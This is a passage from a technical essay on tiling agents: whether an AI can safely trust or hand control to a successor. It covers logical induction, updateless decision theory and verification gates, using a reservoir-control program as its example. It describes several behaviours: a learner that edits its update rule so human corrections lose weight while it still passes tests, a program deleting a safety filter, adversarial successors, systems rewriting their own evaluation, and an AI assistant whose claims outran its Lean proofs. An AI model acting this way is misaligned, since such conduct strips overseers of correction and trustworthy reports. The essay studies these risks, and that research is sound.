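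The algorithm must set such prices so that no trader can profit from them. Traders must respond to prices continuously, without sudden jumps. For example, a trader might buy below 80 cents and sell above it, in amounts that shrink to zero as the price nears 80 cents, so that it doesn't trade at exactly 80 cents. For a trader that deals in many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for an approximation close enough that the trades of day *n* earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars however the statements turn out, which adds up to at most $1 over all time. To handle infinitely many traders, it caps their losses and combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any of them could.

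Traders treat liar sentences the same way. If a sentence means "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", traders buy it when its price is below 80 cents and sell it when its price is above. Over a long series of such sentences, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

A logical inductor that starts from Peano Arithmetic also comes to trust that short enough proofs in Peano Arithmetic won't reach a contradiction. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price of "no contradiction has a proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" tends to $1 as *n* increases. The inductor learns this pattern in time to be nearly certain on day *n*, even if *f*(*n*) is too large for anyone to search all those proofs by then. It can learn the same about a stronger theory such as ZFC, if that theory is consistent. The price of the unlimited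 claim "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" never reaches $0 or $1, because nonstandard numbers always remain a possibility. A replacement at the reservoir will only read proofs of limited length, so the limited claim is what matters there.

### Trust in one's later self

Suppose a share in X costs 40 cents today, and the market's estimate of tomorrow's price is 60 cents. A trader could buy X for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay tomorrow's price of X. The next day it sells X and uses the proceeds to keep the promise, making 20 cents whatever the price. To prevent this, today's price must come to match the expected future price, so a logical inductor doesn't keep expecting to change its mind in a particular direction.

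Delegation needs something more specific, because the predecessor wants to know what to make of the cases in which its later self is confident. Let $\varphi_n$ be the claim considered on day *n*, $f(n)$ some later day and $p_n$ a threshold. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big]$$

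Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. $I_n$ works like a dimmer switch. It is 0 if the probability on day $f(n)$ is at or below $p_n$, and it rises smoothly to 1 a little above that. The sign ≳ allows the left side to fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$ gives, roughly:

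$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

So if the inductor learns that its later self will give a claim a probability above *p*, it gives the claim a probability of at least about *p* now. Suppose the program gives a schedule a 40% chance of being safe, and assigns a 30% chance to being more than 95% sure by tomorrow that the schedule is safe. Conditional on becoming that sure, it already puts the chance of safety at about 95% or more. It doesn't need to know the result of tomorrow's calculation to do this, which makes it an instance of Vingean reflection.

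The theorem uses a gradual cut-off because of sentences that resemble the liar paradox, such as "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is certainly false, so the theorem would fail with a sharp cut-off. With a gradual one, the inductor can trust its later self in general and still expect to judge such paradoxical sentences better than its later self does.

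This is a much better result than proof-based agents get, but it is little help to a predecessor that has to decide soon, because the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. An inductor whose prices are changed on finitely many days is still a logical inductor, so the criterion permits any beliefs for the first million days. The theorem also covers only series of claims that an efficient program can write out, and its guarantee is weak for rare cases. If the chance that $I_n$ switches on is shrinking, the permitted shortfall can exceed that chance. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and point out that it doesn't make decisions, including decisions about what to think about.

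In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu discuss *heuristic estimators*, algorithms that take a mathematical claim and some informal arguments and return a best guess that further arguments can overturn. They suggest that such estimators might be able to trust themselves where proof systems can't, but they don't prove this.

### Deferring to somebody else

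An inductor's later self is the same market after more days of trading, but a successor is usually a different system. The predecessor therefore needs a standard for deferring to another system.

The classic standard is the *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, someone who learns that they will assign a claim probability *x* in the future should assign it *x* now. Philosophers apply the same rule to experts. In an example from *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), someone whose weather forecaster assigns rain a 60% chance also assigns it 60%.

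Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues show in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that this rule fails for *modest* experts, who aren't certain what their own probabilities are. A logical inductor is modest because its beliefs about its own prices are only approximately accurate. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a storm tonight at 70% if one is coming and 40% if not, and the reservoir's operators start at 50%. The expert's probability is 70% only when a storm is coming, so operators who learn that figure should be certain of a storm. Under Reflection, they would be only 70% confident.

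A popular repair, *New Reflection*, requires the operators to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning its own probabilities. This requirement is too weak. Imagine an expert that gives a storm a 20% probability when one is coming and 80% when none is. After learning these probabilities, both the expert and the operators would work out whether a storm is coming, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet if the operators let this expert bet on the weather for them, it would lose every time.

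Dorst and colleagues propose instead that to defer to an expert is to prefer that the expert make any decision on one's behalf. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big]\;\ge\;t$$

On the left, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the operators' estimate of any quantity $X$, given that the expert's estimate $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is at least $t$. The modest expert meets this condition. Suppose a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The expert bets on a storm when its probability is 70% and against one when it is 40%, so it always wins, while the operators' own guess wins 0 on average. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

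The condition has the same form as the self-trust theorem, with a threshold on one side and a lower bound on the other. One could say that, in the long run, a logical inductor comes to have something like total trust in its later self about the claims the theorem covers.

Trust on a single subject requires even less agreement. *Local Trust*, a companion post to the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is certain of her own opinions but slightly overconfident. When she gives rain a 75% chance, a listener should give it 70%. Before hearing her forecast, the listener gives rain a 40% chance, but would still do better to let Alice decide any bet on rain than to rely on that 40%. A listener who can hear the forecast before betting should use the 70% instead. The reservoir program cannot do this, because it has to hand over the gate before its replacement forms an opinion.

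So far the expert has wanted the same things as the person who defers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It considers a successor that is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and a sufficiently rich range of possible actions. The predecessor will then want to delegate every decision only if learning the successor's beliefs and goals would lead it to share the successor's preferences between actions. This requires close to perfect alignment, but delegating a limited set of decisions can make sense with much less alignment if the successor is better informed. The predecessor also has to consider which decisions will come up, since a more capable successor may get into situations the predecessor would never have faced.

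### Two inductors

In a research outline for the MATS training programme, Demski combines these two lines of work. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents AI progress. Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this. The trader that bought X at 40 cents was guaranteed a profit because it could sell X in the same market a day later. If the AI's price for a claim is 90 cents and the human price is 60, a trader in the human market can't sell in the AI's market. It can only buy at 60 and wait for a proof or for the human price to rise. If the AI's prices have usually been better on claims that people later settled, traders that copy them will profit, and the human prices should come to follow the AI's. But the traders must be able to find out the AI's prices without much computation, and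 they learn only from claims that somebody settles. A successor could be right about every claim that humans ever check and wrong about the rest. Moral questions look especially hard to handle this way, because people are unsure about them and may never reach a proof.

A 2026 progress note, *What comes with cheap math*, describes an attempt to extend the results of Dorst and colleagues to logical inductors. Its author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, did most of the work by chatting with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, which they asked to verify everything in Lean. The author hadn't yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, and had several times found big gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had checked, so the results aren't yet safe to rely on. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is a decent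 model of trust.

The author also lists problems that would remain even if every proof were correct. The model uses a naive decision theory and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a flood forecast that causes the flood because the operators act on it. It also covers only which objective to give an AI system, not whether training would produce a system that pursues it.

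## When does an expected-utility maximiser choose not to change itself?

An agent can completely trust its later self's beliefs and still want to change how that self acts on them. This happens when its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to choose actions, favours one action in advance and a different one when it has to act. Such an agent has a reason to replace the rule, so its successors may not use it.

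Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from 2009, shows the conflict. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the player $100 if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The player knows all of this.

Before the flip, a player who would pay gains ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 on average, and one who would refuse gains nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying costs $10 and gains nothing. An agent that follows *causal decision theory*, which picks the action with the best effects, refuses. So does one that follows *evidential decision theory*, which picks the action that would be the best news. Both treat the result as settled when they choose. If either agent hears about the game before the flip, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that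 pays.

Threats cause the same problem. Demski and colleagues point out that these agents might wish they could credibly threaten anyone who breaks a contract. But the agents don't carry out the threat once someone has broken the contract, because doing so would only leave the agents worse off.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the agent's reason to rewrite itself. An agent that follows UDT chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows. It therefore pays Omega the $10 without needing to commit in advance. Many people find this hard to accept, since the agent knows it will get nothing for the money. The same reasoning would lead it to carry out a ruinous threat that had already failed to deter anyone, which is a worrying trait in a powerful successor. UDT is still a natural starting point for designing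 an agent that doesn't want to replace its own decision theory.

### One response at a time, or all of them at once

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, takes the observation *o* that the agent has just made and looks for the best response to it:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big(u \mid \text{I respond to } o \text{ with } a\big)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility, and the expectation uses the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. Maximising this expectation handles counterfactual mugging, where there is only one decision to make, but it can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself.

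Suppose somebody offers the agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these payoffs throughout. If it gives a probability of *q* to its other press being green, then green is worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below one third. An agent that starts out with a low opinion of its own coordination can therefore end up with $5 when it could have had $10. (If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, a single response would settle both, and it would press green.)

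Dai fixed this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole *policy*, meaning a complete list of responses to every possible observation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E\big(u \mid \text{my policy is } \pi\big)$$

This agent compares green-green with red-red directly and takes the $10. But comparing policies this way requires an enormous amount of computation. Even if the reservoir program only had to choose between opening and closing the gate after each of a day's 10⁴⁸ possible sequences of readings, it would have 2 to the power of 10⁴⁸ policies to compare.

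### Self-modification as an action

People had long expected UDT agents to choose not to modify themselves, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem proving this when they wrote *Understanding Trust*. Their proofs, which they describe as mathematical sketches, treat self-modification as one of the agent's possible actions.

Suppose the reservoir program sets the pump at dusk and decides whether to open the gate at dawn. Its policy is to pump slowly at dusk and keep the gate shut at dawn. But one action available at dusk is to pump slowly and also overwrite the dawn response with "open the gate". For every such self-modifying action, the model includes a pretend version that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged. In Demski and colleagues' example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron has a counterpart that makes the same movements without rewiring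 anything.

The *effective policy* replaces each self-modification with its pretend version and includes the forced responses directly. In this example, the agent pumps slowly at dusk while only pretending to overwrite anything, then opens the gate at dawn. Its outward behaviour is the same as under the original policy, but it never rewrites itself.

This requires that modifications never conflict over the same response or trigger each other in an endless loop. Every modification must also succeed with certainty, and what it changes can't depend on the current policy.

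### Fairness and coordination

An environment could simply pay agents to rewrite themselves, and then no decision theory would hold them back. Any theorem therefore needs an assumption that the world is *fair*, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. It would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk somewhere else. Punishing it for being written in C++ would be unfair. For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. (*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a comparable assumption for agents that can alter their utility function.)

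The theorem for UDT 1.1 holds because any policy that involves rewriting has an effective policy that doesn't, and by fairness the two are worth the same. So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites it.

This is nearly trivial, and Demski and colleagues say that it isn't very satisfying. The agent chooses all its responses in one huge calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. It knows what it will do at dawn because it has already chosen it. Under the Vingean principle, an agent can't know this about a smarter successor.

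Fairness is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Programs that read each other's code, like FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, may respond differently to two opponents that behave identically if one is easier to prove things about. An agent facing such programs could gain by rewriting its own code in a more readable style.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because the agent considers each response separately while still uncertain about the others. But an agent that might press red twice has a good reason to rewrite itself, because if it could press green and force its other press to be green too, it would be sure of $10. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume *policy coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each single response in that policy to be at least as good as its own response. The button example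 violates this assumption because green-green is the better policy, but the agent judges a single green press to be worse than a red one.

Suppose that at dusk the agent strictly prefers a rewriting action to every ordinary one. By fairness, its effective policy is worth exactly as much as its actual policy. By policy coordination, the agent must then rate the effective policy's dusk action, which is an ordinary one, at least as highly as rewriting. This contradicts the supposition.

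The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. It assumes that the agent's separate judgements never lead it astray, and concludes that the agent sees no need to correct them. It uses no facts about how the agent decides. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### Trusting a choice one has not worked out

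Their last theorem for UDT 1.0 brings the decision procedure in. It limits each self-modification to changing one response to one other observation, and the forced response can't itself be a self-modification. At the reservoir, the dusk program may overwrite a single dawn response. Let V be the value of the best combination of an ordinary dusk action and a dawn action. The argument then runs:

1. Doing *a* at dusk and forcing *b* at dawn is worth the same as merely doing *a*, given that the dawn program was going to do *b* anyway. This is a more detailed version of fairness.
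2. No combination is worth more than V, so rewriting is worth at most V.
3. Suppose the dusk program learns that the dawn program will do its part of the best combination, but not what that part is. The dusk program still expects at least V from its best ordinary action. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *Faith in Joint Argmax*. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest.)
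4. The dawn action in the best combination is also the one that UDT 1.0 picks when it considers dawn alone. This assumption, *action coordination*, excludes the case of the two buttons.
5. The dusk program is certain that the dawn program follows UDT 1.0. By step 4, it already knows that the dawn program will do its part, so it expects at least V without learning anything new.

Rewriting is worth at most V and some ordinary action is worth at least V, so the program never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

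This argument is Vingean. The dusk program doesn't know whether the gate will be open or shut tomorrow, but it knows the dawn program's rule and leaves the decision alone because it expects that rule to choose well. An earlier version of the proof needed a stronger form of action coordination, in which learning one action never changes which other action is best. That would exclude most reservoir operations, because whether to open the gate at dawn usually depends on how much the program pumped overnight. The final version allows the two decisions to affect each other, provided that the dawn program would find its part of the best combination on its own.

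The weak point is step 3. Suppose the dusk program has examined dawn response number 412 and estimates its value at 10, higher than any other response. It estimates the value of "whichever response turns out best" at only 7, because it has not worked out that this is number 412. Forcing number 412 then looks better by 3 than leaving the choice open, although the dawn program would have chosen number 412 anyway. The program restricts its later choice because it can estimate the value of a particular action more easily than the value of a good decision.

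Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the program to value the unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could expect strong moves but could not put an exact value on the next one.

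The assumption also forbids the program to underrate its later choices but allows it to overrate them by any amount. A program with absurd confidence in its dawn decisions would satisfy the assumption and leave a bad decision procedure unchanged.

### What the theorem does not reach

Replacing the reservoir program would change its response to nearly every reading, but the theorem covers one changed response at a time. Demski and colleagues expect this limit can be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changes infinitely many of its responses will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

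The theorem also sets no limit on the agent's computation. It has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. The self-describing probabilities of Christiano and colleagues would allow this, but they are uncomputable. Another tool, *reflective oracles*, lets an agent model itself by assuming computations that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own. As *seeking collaborators* explains, this doesn't achieve Vingean reflection, because the agent can foresee its own actions in detail.

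Having no strict preference for change is weaker than wanting to stay the same. If the reservoir program is sure that the filter on its commands will never make a difference, it is indifferent between keeping the filter and deleting it. The program could therefore break the tie by deleting a safety measure that matters to the operators but doesn't affect its own expected utility.

The theorem also differs from the problem of delegation in a more basic way, because it describes an agent that can't gain by changing itself, whereas the reservoir program would gain from a replacement that forecasts better. The way of deciding ought to persist while the knowledge and computing power behind it grow. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* suggests studying this on a small scale by taking a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, altering its code slightly so that it plays worse, and finding out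 when the altered program would correctly repair itself. Once that works, one could increase the damage.

### Committing from a bad starting point

UDT has a particular problem with agents that have limited computing power. Demski and colleagues would like to combine UDT with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that does what it would have wanted to commit to at the start would therefore be acting on beliefs it held before it had done any reasoning.

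They explore a remedy through a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the player watches some practice flips first. If, on tails, Omega asks what the player would have done after seeing the same flips, paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in a row the chance is exactly 10/11, so it takes ten in a row to make a UDT agent refuse. If Omega instead averages what the player would have done over all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent pays whatever it saw, as it would with a fair coin.

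A UDT agent learns from evidence in the ordinary way unless its response also affects what it gets in cases where the evidence came out differently. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for the results of thinking. An agent should use a calculation it finished this morning, even if it would have guessed the answer wrongly on its first day, unless it has a specific reason not to.

Nobody has yet worked out how to state this properly. The conclusions of a long calculation aren't observations in the usual sense, so Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as what it observes. A sentence stating the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so a logical inductor has no probability for that sentence. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification of logical induction supplies the missing probabilities by treating each day's new prices as evidence. However, its rules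 still allow an inductor to assign probability 1 to tomorrow's prices equalling today's. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would yield a more realistic tiling theorem.

### Errors that average out

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), written for the ILIAD conference, changes a different part of the model. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation, instead of treating self-modifying actions as a separate class with known and certain effects. This fits real machines better. Starting a large pump might cause a voltage drop that corrupts the reservoir program's memory, though nobody would list it as a self-modification. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

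*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption about unknown choices. It is an undated note on a personal website, with no named author and no sign of peer review, so its theorems need checking before anyone relies on them. The website belongs to a mathematics PhD student who goes by Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects. Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), is probably the author, judging by the matching titles and first names.

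The note first covers the case where the agent underrates its unknown choice by some amount ε. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the later steps don't enlarge the error, so the agent sees an advantage of at most ε in rewriting itself. In the example above, ε and the apparent advantage of forcing response number 412 are both 3.

The note next lets the agent learn by facing the same decision repeatedly, using a model from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's work on bounded rationality. Each hypothesis specifies combinations of actions to take, with a predicted reward for each, and the agent tests these predictions against the rewards it receives. Under the model's conditions, the average error per round shrinks to zero. The note argues that the same is true of errors about which action is best and about whether the later self will find it.

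The remaining structural condition is that what the agent does in one situation must carry no information about what it will do in the other. An example from the note, adapted here to the reservoir, shows why. Suppose pumping slowly is worth 0.9 if the gate opens at dawn and 0.2 if it stays shut, while pumping fast is worth 0.8 and 0.1. Slow pumping is better in both cases. But if the program believes that a version of itself that pumps slowly would keep the gate shut and a version that pumps fast would open it, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and pumps fast.

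The note offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can restrict itself to arrangements in which it can check that its actual dusk action is the best one to pair with each possible dawn action, though these may not include the best arrangement overall. Or it can commit to exploring by trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but at an ever lower rate. Exploration never requires the agent to modify itself, because by fairness it learns just as much by voluntarily performing the response that the modification would force.

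Even if the mathematics is right, an average error that shrinks to zero gives weak protection against permanent changes. Suppose the agent's error is 1 on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and zero on all others. By round one million it has made seven such errors, an average of 0.000007 per round, and it will keep making them forever. It could rewrite itself on any of those rounds. Exploration is a more serious problem at a real reservoir, where trying "every combination" includes pumping hard all night and keeping the gate shut at dawn, which could collapse the wall. The theorem assumes that each combination yields the same average reward whenever the agent tries it, which is no longer true after a collapse.

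The note is also still limited to one changed response, and it assumes that predecessor and successor share the same beliefs. It leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, such as the reservoir's replacement.

### Keeping the top level fixed

A system may not need to trust its own modifications if it can't make the important ones. In the discussion under *seeking collaborators*, a commenter proposes assuming a "fixed meta level", meaning a top-level learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough to produce very capable systems below it. The Löbian obstacle would then matter mainly for systems that reach superintelligence by rewriting themselves, and researchers could look for good properties in something simpler. The commenter thinks current deep learning already fits this description, since people choose the training algorithm and don't know what algorithm the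 trained network runs.

In reply, Demski partly grants the point about Löb's theorem. Demski has lost interest in the approach based on it, because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need fewer suspicious-looking solutions. Demski also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system, including that those properties persist, than to prove that every single action is safe.

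Demski asks of the fixed level how anyone would become confident that such a system wasn't fully improving itself. If nobody knows what algorithm training has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually converge to doesn't help much, because convergence takes too long in any interesting learning system. The commenter answers that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would imply that its inner parts were contained, but doubts that people could learn to set up such training within two decades.

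A fixed level solves the problem when it directly controls what matters, as the filter at the reservoir does, but a fixed learning algorithm doesn't have that control. Without changing the algorithm, the network it trained could write a new program, install it on a second computer and connect that computer to the gate. The commenter's proposal therefore needs a further reason to think the trained system won't do this, and finding one is much the same task as proving a tiling theorem. But Demski's remark about convergence also counts against the averaging result, which establishes trust only in the long run, without showing when the errors will be small.

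## How do the two obstacles act on each other?

The reservoir program can't prove in general that its replacement reasons soundly, and the guarantees about probabilities hold only in the long run. If it has to hand over control of the gate before the next storm, it must rely on evidence, such as the replacement's performance in simulated storms, its record on easier jobs or its code. This evidence is a proxy for trustworthiness. A program that compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best evidence is optimising that proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to its choice of successor.

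A good track record is evidence of reliability only under familiar conditions. Suppose a replacement has run for 300 days without a mistake. If it made mistakes on 1% of days, it would have had only a 5% chance of such a run, so its error rate on days like those is probably lower. But according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of Demski's research programme, an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose. Inspection has a similar weakness. In the web text from MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a set of prior beliefs can foresee the problems with proposals optimised to look good to those same beliefs, and they think a person's judgement certainly couldn't.

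### Choosing a successor by a test

Suppose 1% of candidate designs are trustworthy, and a certain test passes all of the trustworthy designs and 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 designs, 100 trustworthy ones and 99 untrustworthy ones pass, so a design that passes has about a 50% chance of being trustworthy. That is a big improvement on 1%, but few operators would hand over a dam at those odds.

Testing more designs doesn't change this figure if the predecessor takes the first one that passes, but it matters a great deal if the predecessor also ranks the designs that pass. Suppose it tests 500, finds ten that pass and picks the one that stores the most water. If untrustworthy designs always store more, because they take risks with the wall, the choice is safe only when all ten are trustworthy, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000.

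A second test with the same error rate would raise the confidence from 50% to 99%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two simulators that both model the water surface as flat would pass the same bad designs.

The 50% figure also holds only if nobody used the test to produce the designs. If a developer adjusts each program until it passes, nearly all the untrustworthy ones pass too, and the confidence falls back to about 1%. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase and finds somebody who speaks French. The other puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain phrase in French, and the next passer-by looks it up. The post supports using a detector to choose between finished systems, but acknowledges that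 a poor one helps little. If trustworthy systems are only twice as likely to pass as untrustworthy ones, a pass raises the confidence from 1% to 2%.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that how well developers can measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training. This is a good reason to keep some tests in reserve. But a developer who revises and resubmits every rejected program is slowly training on the reserved tests too.

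Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and varied enough space of candidates is bound to contain some with adversarial strategies. A predecessor that searches hard enough for a helper may therefore find one that works against it, even if nobody intended that.

### A test at every handover

A chain of successors needs a test at every step. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that decides on an endless series of proposed changes. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the $\delta_n$ to have a finite sum, which limits the total risk, and the $t_n$ to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving. If safe and unsafe changes can get the same test results, then

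$$t_n \;\le\; C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and $C$ depends on $\beta$ and on how far the two sets of results overlap. Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time so that $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, and take $\beta = 3/4$. Then $t_n$ is at most $C/n^{1.5}$, and these values add up to less than $2.7C$ however long the series runs. The gate has kept the risk down by rejecting nearly everything.

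Scrivens proves this for any schedule on which the risk falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, given a condition on the overlap. The inequality is standard. The result does not cover a gate whose risk falls more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, which may be able to meet both demands.

Scrivens calculates that across a million changes with a total risk of 1, a proof-based gate accepts about 500,000 safe changes, while the best possible test accepts about 87 if safe and unsafe changes score one standard deviation apart. If they scored five standard deviations apart, the same formula would give nearly 600,000, so a good enough test can match a proof for any fixed number of changes. However, Scrivens measured separations below 0.1 in three systems, which suggests that weak tests are more realistic.

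The proof-based gate avoids the limit because it never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens's version accepts a change only if it is too small to move the system's behaviour across a safety boundary. Like the filter on the pump and gate, this is a fixed check, so it doesn't require trust in a successor's reasoning. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes. But the guarantee there relied on an estimate of how strongly the model's parameters affect its behaviour, so the predecessor would again be relying on evidence.

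The system in this analysis also can't rewrite the gate. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system can revise how it evaluates its own updates, a higher score may only reflect a change in what the system measures, and earlier verification may no longer apply.

### Fifty generations

Suppose that each generation passes the intended goal on to the next with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The goal then survives fifty handovers with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a similar calculation by Jack Clark, in which a method's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

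The assumption that handovers fail independently is doubtful. Suppose half of all design methods never lose the goal and the other half lose it in 2% of handovers. The average risk at the first handover is still 1%, but the chance of the goal surviving fifty is about 0.68, because the chains that last are mostly the ones with the good method. In the extreme case, a single flaw either ruins the first handover or never appears, and the chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99. These higher chances are only partly reassuring, because generations that share a method probably share its blind spots, so if the goal is lost, it might be that none of them notice. The risk could also grow as successors become harder to check. If it rises steadily from 1% to 2% over the fifty handovers, the goal survives with probability 0.47.

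Later correction can help much more. Suppose that whenever a generation has lost the goal, somebody restores it by the next handover with probability 0.2. Generation 50 then has the right goal with probability 0.95, and the probability stays at that level for later generations. But if correction stops working after generation 25, the probability falls to 0.74 by generation 50 and keeps falling.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that behavioural tests may not reveal when correction has stopped working. They describe a learner that takes in task rewards and human corrections, and edits its own update rule until the corrections carry almost no weight. The learner still performs well and passes familiar tests. This is a position paper supported by a small synthetic study, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how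 often it does.

A goal can also disappear without any copying errors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which humans no longer control which AI systems reproduce. If fully aligned systems reproduce 5% less than self-directed ones in each AI generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 0.077 of its starting value after fifty generations. A population that started evenly split between the two would then be about 7% aligned. Humans could offset this by continuing to reward aligned systems.

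### What a proof leaves out

The dependence also runs the other way, because a proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. A proof that every later replacement will keep the sensor reading under 30 metres wouldn't guarantee that the water stays behind the wall.

The same can happen when the written property is improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that changes itself only when it has a formal proof that the change raises its utility on its current evidence. Suppose the learner predicts overflows from rainfall by fitting a polynomial, and may add a higher power of rainfall whenever this improves the fit. With powers up to 29, it can fit any pattern in 30 past storms, including coincidences. Each change is provably an improvement by the learner's own standard, but the resulting polynomial may be useless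 for predicting overflows in the next storm.

Wang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the complexity of the predictors it can reach is limited. They propose accepting a change only if it clearly improves performance on fresh data and stays under a complexity cap. They assume independent data from a fixed source. Their theorem covers whether a system can still learn and doesn't address whether it keeps its goal.

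### Does an agent keep the goal it has?

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent agent will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, formalizes this argument and finds that whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it judges the future.

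Suppose the reservoir program could replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. If it carries on as it is, it earns 0.8 an hour by its present standard. A version that scored everything equally would have no reason to look after the reservoir and would earn, say, 0.3. Each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady score of 1 is worth 10 in total. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which in this example would value the two options as follows:

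| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future choices to come from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either version | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present self | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its modified self | 8 | 3 |

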